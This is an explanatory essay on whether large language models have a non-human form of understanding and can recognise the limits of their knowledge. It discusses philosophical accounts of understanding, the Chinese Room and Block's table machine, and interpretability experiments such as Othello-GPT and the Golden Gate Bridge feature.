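# Whether AI systems have non-human forms of understanding and know their own limits

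## What exactly is being claimed?

Large language models are the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a neural network, a system with many adjustable numbers, that learns to predict the next piece of a text and is usually then trained to act as an assistant. Current models hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about which words for mental abilities, if any, apply to them. Two claims recur in that disagreement, often together. One is that language models understand things in a non-human way. The other is that they can tell what they know from what they do not.

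Addition is a small example of the first claim. A person adding 36 and 59 on paper adds the 6 and the 9, writes down 5 and carries 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 reaches 95 along several paths at once. One part of the network estimates the sum at around 92, other parts work out its last digit, and the network combines the results. If this counts as understanding how numbers combine, it differs from the understanding taught in school.

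The second claim is that AI systems know their own limits. Most people, if asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, know at once that they do not know. A model with this ability would have some internal signal that it lacks the answer, and would decline to answer instead of producing a plausible name.

Either claim could be true without the other. A telephone directory on a computer returns "no entry" for every name it lacks, so it reports the limits of its contents perfectly, but nobody thinks it understands anything. Conversely, a chess program may evaluate positions in ways no grandmaster could follow, yet it has to move every turn, even in positions it evaluates badly. A doctor, too, can understand medicine well and still be a poor judge of when a diagnosis is wrong. So a model that declines exactly the questions it would have got wrong has not thereby shown that it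 understands the subject, and a detailed account of how a network adds does not establish whether it can tell easy sums from hard ones.

The two claims are connected in one way, because some writers count self-knowledge as part of human understanding. Beckmann and Queloz, for instance, credit people with the ability to notice their own mental shortcuts and override them. On that view, a model without self-monitoring could not understand as people do. But the first claim is about non-human understanding, so it could still be true.

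### Where the first claim comes from

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023), a paper by two researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, is the usual source for the claim. It describes a dispute between two camps and suggests a way past it. One camp held that the models of the day truly understood language, if not yet at a human level. The other held that text alone teaches a model the form of language but none of its meaning, so a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt one. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

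Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as needing little data and compressing it into simple models with clear causes, as when Newton's account of gravity replaced Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles. Language models instead start with an enormous store of statistical correlations. Researchers normally treat a correct answer that rests on such correlations as a kind of cheating. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of argument comprehension, but a research group noticed that the presence of words like "not" helped to predict the right option. When the group altered the test to remove those cues, BERT did no better than guessing.

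Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that if correlations at a large enough scale gave a system abilities that people lack, it might no longer make sense to call those correlations shortcuts. Such a system might have a novel form of understanding. Their examples are DeepMind's AlphaZero and AlphaFold, which seem to bring an "alien" intuition to chess and to predicting protein shapes. These machines might be "new species in a larger zoo of related concepts", each suited to different problems. Systems like language models would do best on problems that call for huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and human minds on problems where knowledge is scarce and causes are clear.

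People who quote the zoo metaphor tend to leave out its qualifications. The paper says only that the idea "could thus be argued", and only if the models really do succeed through correlation. Krakauer was even more cautious in public. In the Santa Fe Institute's report on the paper, he likened language models to an abacus and warned against confusing possession of the tool with "having an understanding". When Nautilus asked him whether GPT-4 understands what people tell it, in *Does GPT-4 really understand what we’re saying?* (2023), he answered "Yes and no", because researchers who give opposite answers may not share a concept of understanding.

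The proposal's weakness is that it offers no test to distinguish a new kind of understanding from very good prediction without understanding. A sceptic can accept every fact about AlphaFold and still say that it only predicts. Any test of this kind would depend on an account of what understanding is, and there are several such accounts.

### Who asserts and who denies each claim

Beckmann and Queloz make the fullest current case for the first claim. Drawing on studies of models' inner workings, they argue that language models contain structures that can literally be called "understanding". They also find "a profound alienness" in these models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side with little central control. Some of these mechanisms embody real principles, while others are no better than rote memory.

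Others make weaker claims. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue only that it is premature to rule understanding out. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says models have "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains" but not the human, experiential kind, because they lack bodies, lasting internal states and the ability to go on learning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more limited concession, Yildirim and Paul's notion of "instrumental knowledge". On this view, a model has statistical connections good enough for useful predictions but no conceptual grasp of what they are about.

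Outright denials rest on different arguments. Durt and Krämer, in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on language models, quote the zoo passage and reply that "understanding" may be the wrong concept altogether, since different means can reach the same ends and something can produce a meaningful text without grasping meaning. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) starts from Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. It argues that understanding rests on shared human practices, and that a model takes no part in them however fluent its sentences are. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reject both claims. They argue that a language model is not a knower of any kind, and that metacognition, the monitoring of one's own knowledge, is one of seven ways it differs from people.

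Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks models understand just as people do. Those who deny that models understand insist on the difference at least as strongly as Beckmann and Queloz do. Both sides expect evidence that models work differently from people, so such evidence does little to settle the first claim. They disagree about whether what models do is understanding.

The dispute over the second claim is narrower and more experimental. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. The models tended to abstain when their internal confidence was low. Artificially raising one model's confidence made it abstain less often, and lowering it made it abstain more often. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports partial success with substantial gaps, while *LLMs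 Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) denies the claim. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, because a model's confidence can be right on average (good calibration) and still be a poor guide to which particular answers are wrong.

### Three senses of "non-human"

Writers call AI "alien" for largely unrelated reasons, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) separates several of them. A system may outperform people, pursue goals its makers never intended, or come up with ideas that people were unlikely to reach but can follow once they see them. None of this requires a non-human way of understanding. For example, a system could outperform people by thinking exactly as a person does, only faster. Three other senses of "alien" matter for the question of non-human understanding.

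One is a different process, in which the system reaches an answer by a route people do not take, as in the sum above. "Process" here means what happens inside a finished model while it works on an answer. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, uses the word differently in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that machine intelligence "comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence", but he means the process that produces a model, a simple optimisation step repeated an enormous number of times. An unusual origin makes unusual processing likely but does not guarantee it.

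Another sense is different concepts, where the system draws distinctions that people do not have. A mild version exists between human languages. Russian speakers must distinguish lighter blue, *goluboy*, from darker blue, *siniy*, while English speakers can call both "blue", though they can see the difference and learn the words. Pierucci and colleagues describe a much stronger version, in which researchers might locate a distinction inside a model, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, but still have no way of stating what the distinction is. They acknowledge that whether trained models contain and use such distinctions is an open empirical question.

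The last sense is a different pattern of failure, in which the system goes wrong where people would not. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell gives the example of puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" GPT-3 did well on these. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then tried the puzzles with a made-up alphabet, in which some letters had swapped places or symbols stood in for letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models they tested did substantially worse.

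A system can differ from people in one of these senses but not the others. A pocket calculator uses a different process, adding in binary, but it uses no concept that people lack and almost never gets a sum wrong. Of the three, failures are the easiest to observe but the hardest to interpret. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a given test. A system can fail because of something incidental to the ability being tested, just as it can succeed by using a superficial cue, so an odd mistake doesn't by itself prove that the system uses an odd process or lacks the ability.

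### How a language model works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". In its main phase of training, pretraining, the network processes trillions of words and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, to improve its estimate of

P(next token | all the tokens so far),

the probability of each possible next token given the text up to that point. This is next-token prediction. After "To be or not to", a trained model gives "be" a high probability. To write a whole reply it chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Many people conclude that a model therefore does nothing except predict words. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy", since the goal that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does.

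To make a prediction, the network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which revises the list using the surrounding text. The numbers computed at each layer are the model's activations. The activations for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, but if "baseball" came earlier in the passage, later layers can drop the animal meaning.

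Activations are lists of numbers, so each list marks a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that represents a property or thing. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a chosen property from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes the score **w** · **x** + b, where **x** is the list of activations and the probe learns **w** and b from labelled examples; a positive score means that the property is present. Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar probe, with some extra processing steps, that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy using activations from the twelfth layer of a small model, Llama-3-8B. A successful probe shows that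 the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Steering can show that a model uses a representation. Researchers add a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs and see what changes. When they set the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it said that it was the bridge.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out one identifiable computation. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activates features for Texas, which then lead to the answer "Austin."

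The probabilities that a model computes for the next token also measure its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues gave models questions like the one about the Rosenblatt Award, each with four numbered answers, and read off the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "4". A model that gives one option a probability of 0.9 is in a different state from a model that gives it 0.3, even though both may print the same answer. The researchers also asked each model to rate its certainty in words, a separate measure that may not agree with the first.

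Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", it may continue with another quiz question. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it on example conversations, and then on human rankings that favour its helpful, honest and harmless replies, so that the most likely continuation of a question becomes an answer.

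## What would count as understanding in a machine?

Philosophers often begin with the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. Knowing a fact can require much less, since a person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, with no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, who describes understanding as grasping "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information".

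"Grasp" is a metaphor. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, offers a criterion that is easier to test, which is whether someone can answer the question "What if things had been different?" A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict which changes to it will matter. Stephen Grimm, another philosopher, compares this ability to having a map that moves. Suppose Z affects S, and S affects both X and R. A person could memorise these as three separate facts. On Grimm's view, to understand the system she must also see that changing Z will affect X and R, but changing R won't affect Z.

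Anyone can ask a machine Woodward's question, but people disagree about what a right answer would prove. Understanding might consist in the ability to answer, or it might be something inside the machine that this ability is only a sign of.

### Four accounts

*Machine understanding* (2026), by Chen, Grimm and colleagues in psychology, philosophy and computer science, builds a framework around that distinction. It does not defend its own account of understanding, but asks anyone who says that a system understands something to specify the system, the thing understood and the account of understanding. For example, in the question "Does GPT-4 understand language?", "GPT-4" could mean GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with internet access, or GPT-4 together with a person who guides its reasoning. "Language" could mean English grammar or the meanings of words.

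On a model-based account, understanding something means having the right internal structure, such as a representation of how its parts depend on one another. A common worry is that a system might have this structure but not use it. If a brain scan showed that a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the student kept misapplying the law, few teachers would say she understood it.

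An ability-based account defines understanding by what a system can do. This view has roots in Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, so a person who uses "bottle" properly in different situations understands the word. AI researchers lean towards this account when they treat scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, as a measure of understanding. But a benchmark has a limited number of questions, while the ability it is supposed to reveal is general.

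Either account can be combined with a requirement about causal history (etiology). Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in the same state, but it has never met her. Anyone who thinks the system understands Alex and not Alex B. must be relying on the system's history, because nothing else differs.

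The other optional requirement is conscious experience. Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother says that her teenage daughter has no idea what love is. The mother means that the girl has not felt love, not that she doesn't know the word's definition.

### A table and an equation

Chen and colleagues compare the accounts using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and reads the answer from it. EQUATION calculates

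d = ½ × g × t²,

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. For a fall of 2 seconds it gives 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air friction, so it is slightly wrong about real objects. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

| Account of understanding | Which system it favours | Why |
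|---|---|---|
| Ability, judged by the test score | LOOK-UP | It gets more answers right |
| Ability, judged by new cases | EQUATION | It can handle times that are missing from the table |
| Internal model | EQUATION | It represents how distance depends on time, while the table only lists pairs of numbers |
| Causal history | Depends on where each came from | LOOK-UP's entries may be real measurements; the example leaves EQUATION's origin open |
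| Conscious experience | Neither | This requirement gives no ready way to tell the two apart |

The test score is the weakest of these grounds, because LOOK-UP's lead depends on which times the test includes. If the examiners chose times between the table's entries, EQUATION would score higher. A version of EQUATION that accepted g as an input would also do well on Woodward's question. It could calculate that an object on the Moon, where g is about 1.6, falls 3.2 metres in 2 seconds, while LOOK-UP would need a new table to answer.

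AI researchers already reason this way when they treat failure on altered problems as a failure of understanding, as they did with BERT on the test of argument comprehension. The verdict on LOOK-UP is slightly less clear if its entries are real measurements, because they then reflect things that EQUATION ignores, such as the effect of air. Chen and colleagues allow that LOOK-UP might in that case have some narrow understanding of the falls it records, though not of gravity.

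### A table with no gaps

LOOK-UP fails on new cases because its table has gaps. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a table with no gaps. He was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block supposes that a huge team of programmers writes out all those in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say.

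Block imagines a machine that converses with a judge by looking up stored conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and so on. It would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, including any number of what-if questions. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

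If the same holds for understanding, no purely ability-based account can be right. Testing this machine on new cases does not help, because no case is new to it.

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block estimates the number of conversations at around 10^1500, based on 100 sentences with 10^15 possibilities for each, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a definition, and a definition fails if it is wrong about any conceivable case. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami objects instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

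Block's reply works against defining understanding as successful performance, but such performance can still be evidence of how a machine works. Any table that people could actually build would have gaps, so if a real machine succeeds across a wide range of new cases, that is good evidence that it uses something better than a table. Language models certainly are not Block's machine. Millière and Buckner note that these models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text found nowhere in their training data.

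### The Chinese Room

Block's argument allows that a better kind of program might be intelligent, but John Searle argued that no program could understand anything just by running. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written software that answered questions about simple stories, and Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to claims about that software. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. A program supplied with information about restaurants could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story.

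Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to other symbols, going only by their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he would not understand a word. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. He wrote that his own understanding of German was partial, but that the computer's understanding "is zero".

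According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know which symbol meant "hamburger".

That answer assumes that if a process in Searle's head understands Chinese, Searle must understand it too. The computer scientist John McCarthy rejected this assumption in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde knows no Chinese, but Jekyll might know it if the process meets the other conditions for understanding.

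The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives David Cole's reason for distinguishing Searle, the man in the room, from whatever might understand Chinese. If someone asks in Chinese what the room had for breakfast, or what it thinks of Mao, the answer will not be Searle's. One program could even answer in Chinese as one character and in Korean as another. The two could have different memories and each deny knowing the other's language, so they could not both be the man in the room.

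Cole's point shows that Searle's ignorance does not prove that nothing in the room understands. But it gives no reason to think that something does, and Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply assert this without argument. Whether the room understands depends largely on what the rules contain, which Searle leaves vague. A giant table would make the room equivalent to Block's machine, but rules that capture how hunger, restaurants and payment are related would make the case for understanding much stronger on a model-based account.

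In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi similarly argue that language models do understand. They agree with Searle that there is no understanding of Chinese in his original room, but only because its rulebook is so primitive. Part of their argument is more speculative than this point about the rulebook because it uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe meaning.

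Searle later argued more generally that programs work on the form of symbols, minds have meanings, and form is not enough for meaning. The philosopher David Chalmers replied with a parody: recipes are only form, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse a written instruction with the physical process of carrying it out. A running program is also a physical process, with causes and effects in the world, though that leaves open whether they are the right ones for understanding.

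### Can text alone supply meaning?

Millière and Buckner summarise a related argument about language models that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made in 2020. Bender and Koller argued that a model that learns only from text cannot learn meaning at all, because it encounters words but never the things the words are about. It is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Because the argument is about the model's causal history, it would apply however well the model performed. It applies less clearly to models that also learn from images.

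One reply is that people often talk about things they have never encountered. According to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a name refers to a person because a chain of speakers leads back to the original naming, regardless of what the present speaker knows. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. They imagine Lucy, who picks up the name "Peano" from people around her. She has never met Peano, and her only belief about him is false, but she still refers to him when she uses his name. The text that models learn from also has a history, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough to connect a model's words to the world.

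*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Kripke required an intention in addition to a chain of speakers. Someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for whatever the earlier speakers meant, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue past usage. Pepp argues that the intention is unnecessary, because people can pass on a name by repeating it mechanically.

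New names are a harder problem because they have no chain of earlier use. Models seem able to coin them, for example for parts of a picture they have made from keyboard characters. Lederman and Mahowald respond that it may be right to credit models with intentions after all, if that best explains their behavior.

The reply from history blocks Bender and Koller's conclusion that text-trained models must lack meaning, but it does not show that the models understand, because Lucy refers to Peano without understanding anything about him.

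Another reply, closer to the idea of grasping how things are connected, is Piantadosi and Hill's argument that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Nobody can point to justice or to a perpetual motion machine, but people understand both terms through related ideas, and text is full of evidence about those relations. Millière and Buckner mainly worry that a model's statistical patterns might only imitate the inferences that give words their meaning. Only experiments on models' internal structure could settle whether they do.

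### Does understanding need consciousness or truth?

Searle's original argument was about understanding, but by 2010 he was describing its conclusion in terms of consciousness. A link between the two has some intuitive support. A person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still feel that she understands this only when she sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Bourget's *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* contrasts two explanations of such cases. On a phenomenal theory, the conscious experience is part of grasping the fact. On an inferential theory, grasping the fact means being able to draw conclusions from it, and seeing the objects could make that easier.

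The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Many people are confident that they know how a helicopter stays up or how pedals drive a bicycle until they try to explain it. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

The claim that understanding requires consciousness is hardest to defend for subjects like falling objects or arithmetic, where one can ask and answer Woodward's question without mentioning anyone's experience. It is more plausible for understanding a grieving friend, which seems to involve knowing what grief is like. Chen and colleagues suggest that even there, experience might be needed only to build the right internal model, as it might be with love. The understanding would then consist of the model that experience produced.

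Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding must rest on truths. Those who think it need not cite idealisations such as EQUATION, which is false of any object that falls through air but seems to offer more insight than a table of accurate measurements. Defenders of a truth requirement reply that the insight comes from what the formula gets right, not from the simplification.

On either view, a machine's internal model can be inaccurate in detail, but it has to get the main dependencies right. Ptolemy's circles predicted where the planets would appear in the sky, but they couldn't be used to predict what would happen if the Sun disappeared.

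Being right by luck may not be enough for understanding. Kvanvig imagines someone reading a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, all of which her dyslexia happens to turn into truths. Kvanvig thinks she could understand the subject, while Duncan Pritchard thinks she needs a reliable source. The problem is less acute for language models, because training repeatedly adjusts them to fit a large body of text, so their correct answers rarely depend on such an unlikely coincidence.

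### What a non-human kind would require

In another thought experiment in his paper, Block imagines Martians who behave just as people do, trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. For instance, one species might reason directly with sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. He objects to the table machine because it works in one particular way that cannot amount to intelligence, not because it differs from people.

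On a model-based account, a system with non-human understanding would need to have and use an internal structure that captures how the parts of its subject depend on one another, and that structure would have to differ from the ones people use. Mitchell and Krakauer's suggestion that correlations on a huge scale might count as understanding does not meet this standard as it stands, because the correlations would also have to form something more like EQUATION than LOOK-UP.

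Their suggestion is more plausible on an ability-based account, where the system would only need to handle new cases and what-if questions. But on this account, how the system reaches its answers doesn't matter, so a system that matched people on every question would have the same understanding as they do, however strange its workings. The several paths by which Claude adds 36 and 59 would be irrelevant. A system's understanding would count as non-human only if its pattern of successes and failures differed from people's.

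Even if understanding required a certain kind of history, a system would not have to learn as people do. Text or instrument readings might connect it to the world well enough, though in a very unusual way. That connection weakens when a model learns mainly from text that other models produced. Repeated training on such text can also ruin a model's performance, a problem known as model collapse.

If understanding requires experience, non-human understanding would require it too, perhaps of a sort no person has had. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so on that view nobody can yet establish whether any machine has non-human understanding.

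## Do models build an internal picture of the world?

On a model-based account, a language model understands something only if it has the right internal structure. Some chess players can keep a game's position in their heads just from hearing the moves. Researchers have looked for something comparable in chat models and in networks trained on board games or planetary motion.

### Concepts, facts and principles

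Beckmann and Queloz sort their evidence into three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, so that the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of an orange bridge lead to the same internal state. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, some fixed, such as the bridge's location, and others changing, such as the position in a game. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them, as when a small network stops relying on memorised sums in clock arithmetic and learns one procedure for all of them.

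All three tiers assume that some internal states represent things, but correlation alone doesn't make a state a representation. Tree rings correlate with past rainfall without representing it, and any network that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with whatever shaped the text. Beckmann and Queloz therefore look for four further properties. The state should respond to the thing in its various forms (sensitivity) and respond strongly to nothing else (specificity). It should help produce the model's behaviour (causal role). It should also be capable of being wrong, as a map can be wrong about a road.

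The main example in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features while using as few as possible at a time. The largest set had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The researchers did not choose the concepts in advance. They worked out what a feature stood for afterwards by reading the texts that activated it most.

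The evidence for sensitivity is good, since the feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text.

It is less clear how specific the feature is to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The strongest were essentially all references to the bridge, but weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions, so the feature's name fits only its strongest activations. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge.

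The evidence that the feature has a causal role comes from Anthropic's steering experiment. Researchers turned the feature up far above its normal maximum, and Claude said that it was the bridge. This shows that later parts of the network respond to the feature. Because the setting was so high, the result is weaker evidence about how much Claude relies on the feature at ordinary strength.

Claude was also wrong to call itself a bridge, which suggests that it can misapply the concept. But an error requires a standard of correctness, and it isn't obvious where a network would get one. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training supplies it. Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why hearts persisted. Similarly, a feature could acquire the function of tracking the bridge because training kept the settings that made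 it do so, and a strong response to the Brooklyn Bridge would then be a mistake. This condition depends on philosophy more than the other three do, since someone who rejects this theory of functions can accept all the experimental results and still deny that the feature represents anything.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that a network can keep track of a changing situation comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

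For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which players can place a disc (the other four are full from the start). Its input contained no rules and no board, and nothing in it indicated that C4 is next to C5. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

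Memorising games could not explain this. The researchers trained another copy after removing every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so Othello-GPT is not a table like LOOK-UP.

The researchers then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the activations whether the square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%. On the untrained network their error stayed at around 26%, so the improvement must have come from Othello-GPT's training rather than from the more flexible probes computing the board state themselves.

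Next, Li and colleagues changed the network's activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors against 2.59), where memorised games would not help.

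Beckmann and Queloz retell an analogy of Li's. A crow outside a window hears two friends calling out their Othello moves, and after many games it begins to call out legal moves too. One of the friends finds seeds on the crow's perch, arranged like the current board. He rearranges them, and the crow next calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The linear probes failed, so the board may have been present in Othello-GPT only diffusely, as jet streams are in a climate simulation that has no variable for them. An expert program could find the jet streams in the simulation's numbers, but nobody would say that the simulation understands them.

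Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, weakened this objection by changing the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the same rule applies to each, so the researchers trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of whoever moves next. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The older labels were harder for a linear probe because whether a disc is black depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine those two facts correctly.

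Editing the board became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a vector for "mine" at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the vector for "empty".

They took the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", because the first researchers had looked for black and white, the colours a spectator sees. It is also a reason not to call a network alien too soon, since an encoding that had looked tangled turned out to match a human player's viewpoint.

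### Where the board matters less

Othello-GPT does not seem to always work out its moves from its internal board. If it did, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from around move 30, halfway through the game, the legal moves often appeared before the whole board was right. This became more common as the game went on, and the internal board became less accurate. Late in the game, few empty squares are left and many of them are legal moves, so a cruder method may be good enough.

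Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the network may switch between tracking the board and using shortcuts, depending on which is more efficient. But when Nanda and colleagues edited the board in the second half of games, the predicted moves still changed as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network therefore seems to keep using the board alongside something simpler. The late mistakes are also relevant to the condition about error, because there is a fact about which disc is on a square and the internal board sometimes doesn't match it.

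In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. With the full set of random games, every model's error rate for the next move was below 0.1%. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, errors rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, and on tournament games they were above 20%. Pretraining on language often made a model worse at Othello.

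Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' internal activations by looking for a linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's. After the transformation, the activations of different pairs of models had similarity scores between 69% and 97%. Models with quite different designs therefore arrive at similar internal states, but this could be because they use the same shortcuts or because they represent the board in the same way. The evidence is broader than that of the earlier experiments but less direct, because Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the activations. They also used larger networks that they had retrained on Othello, so it remains open whether an ordinary chatbot tracks a game that someone describes to it.

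### Predicting orbits without the law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion by testing how a model uses its knowledge on a new task. Their example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation, which also applied to many other problems. They asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned only the shape of the orbits, as Kepler did, or has also found Newton's law.

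Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means the predictions match the true positions exactly).

To see what lay behind these predictions, they developed an "inductive bias probe". Despite its name, it doesn't read anything from the activations. It examines how a model generalises from a few examples, in four steps:

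1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. In Othello the state is the board, and different lists of moves can lead to the same board.
2. Invent a task in which the answer depends only on the state. For instance, give each possible board a random label, 0 or 1. Then train a copy of the model on a small number of examples.
3. Record the labels that this copy gives to other inputs.
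4. Repeat this with many invented tasks, and compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

Since the labels are random, no single guess about a new board is right or wrong. But if the model generalises by the board, its answers should show a pattern across the tasks. Two quantities measure this:

respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

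Both are necessary. A model that answered 1 every time would respect state perfectly but wouldn't distinguish any states at all.

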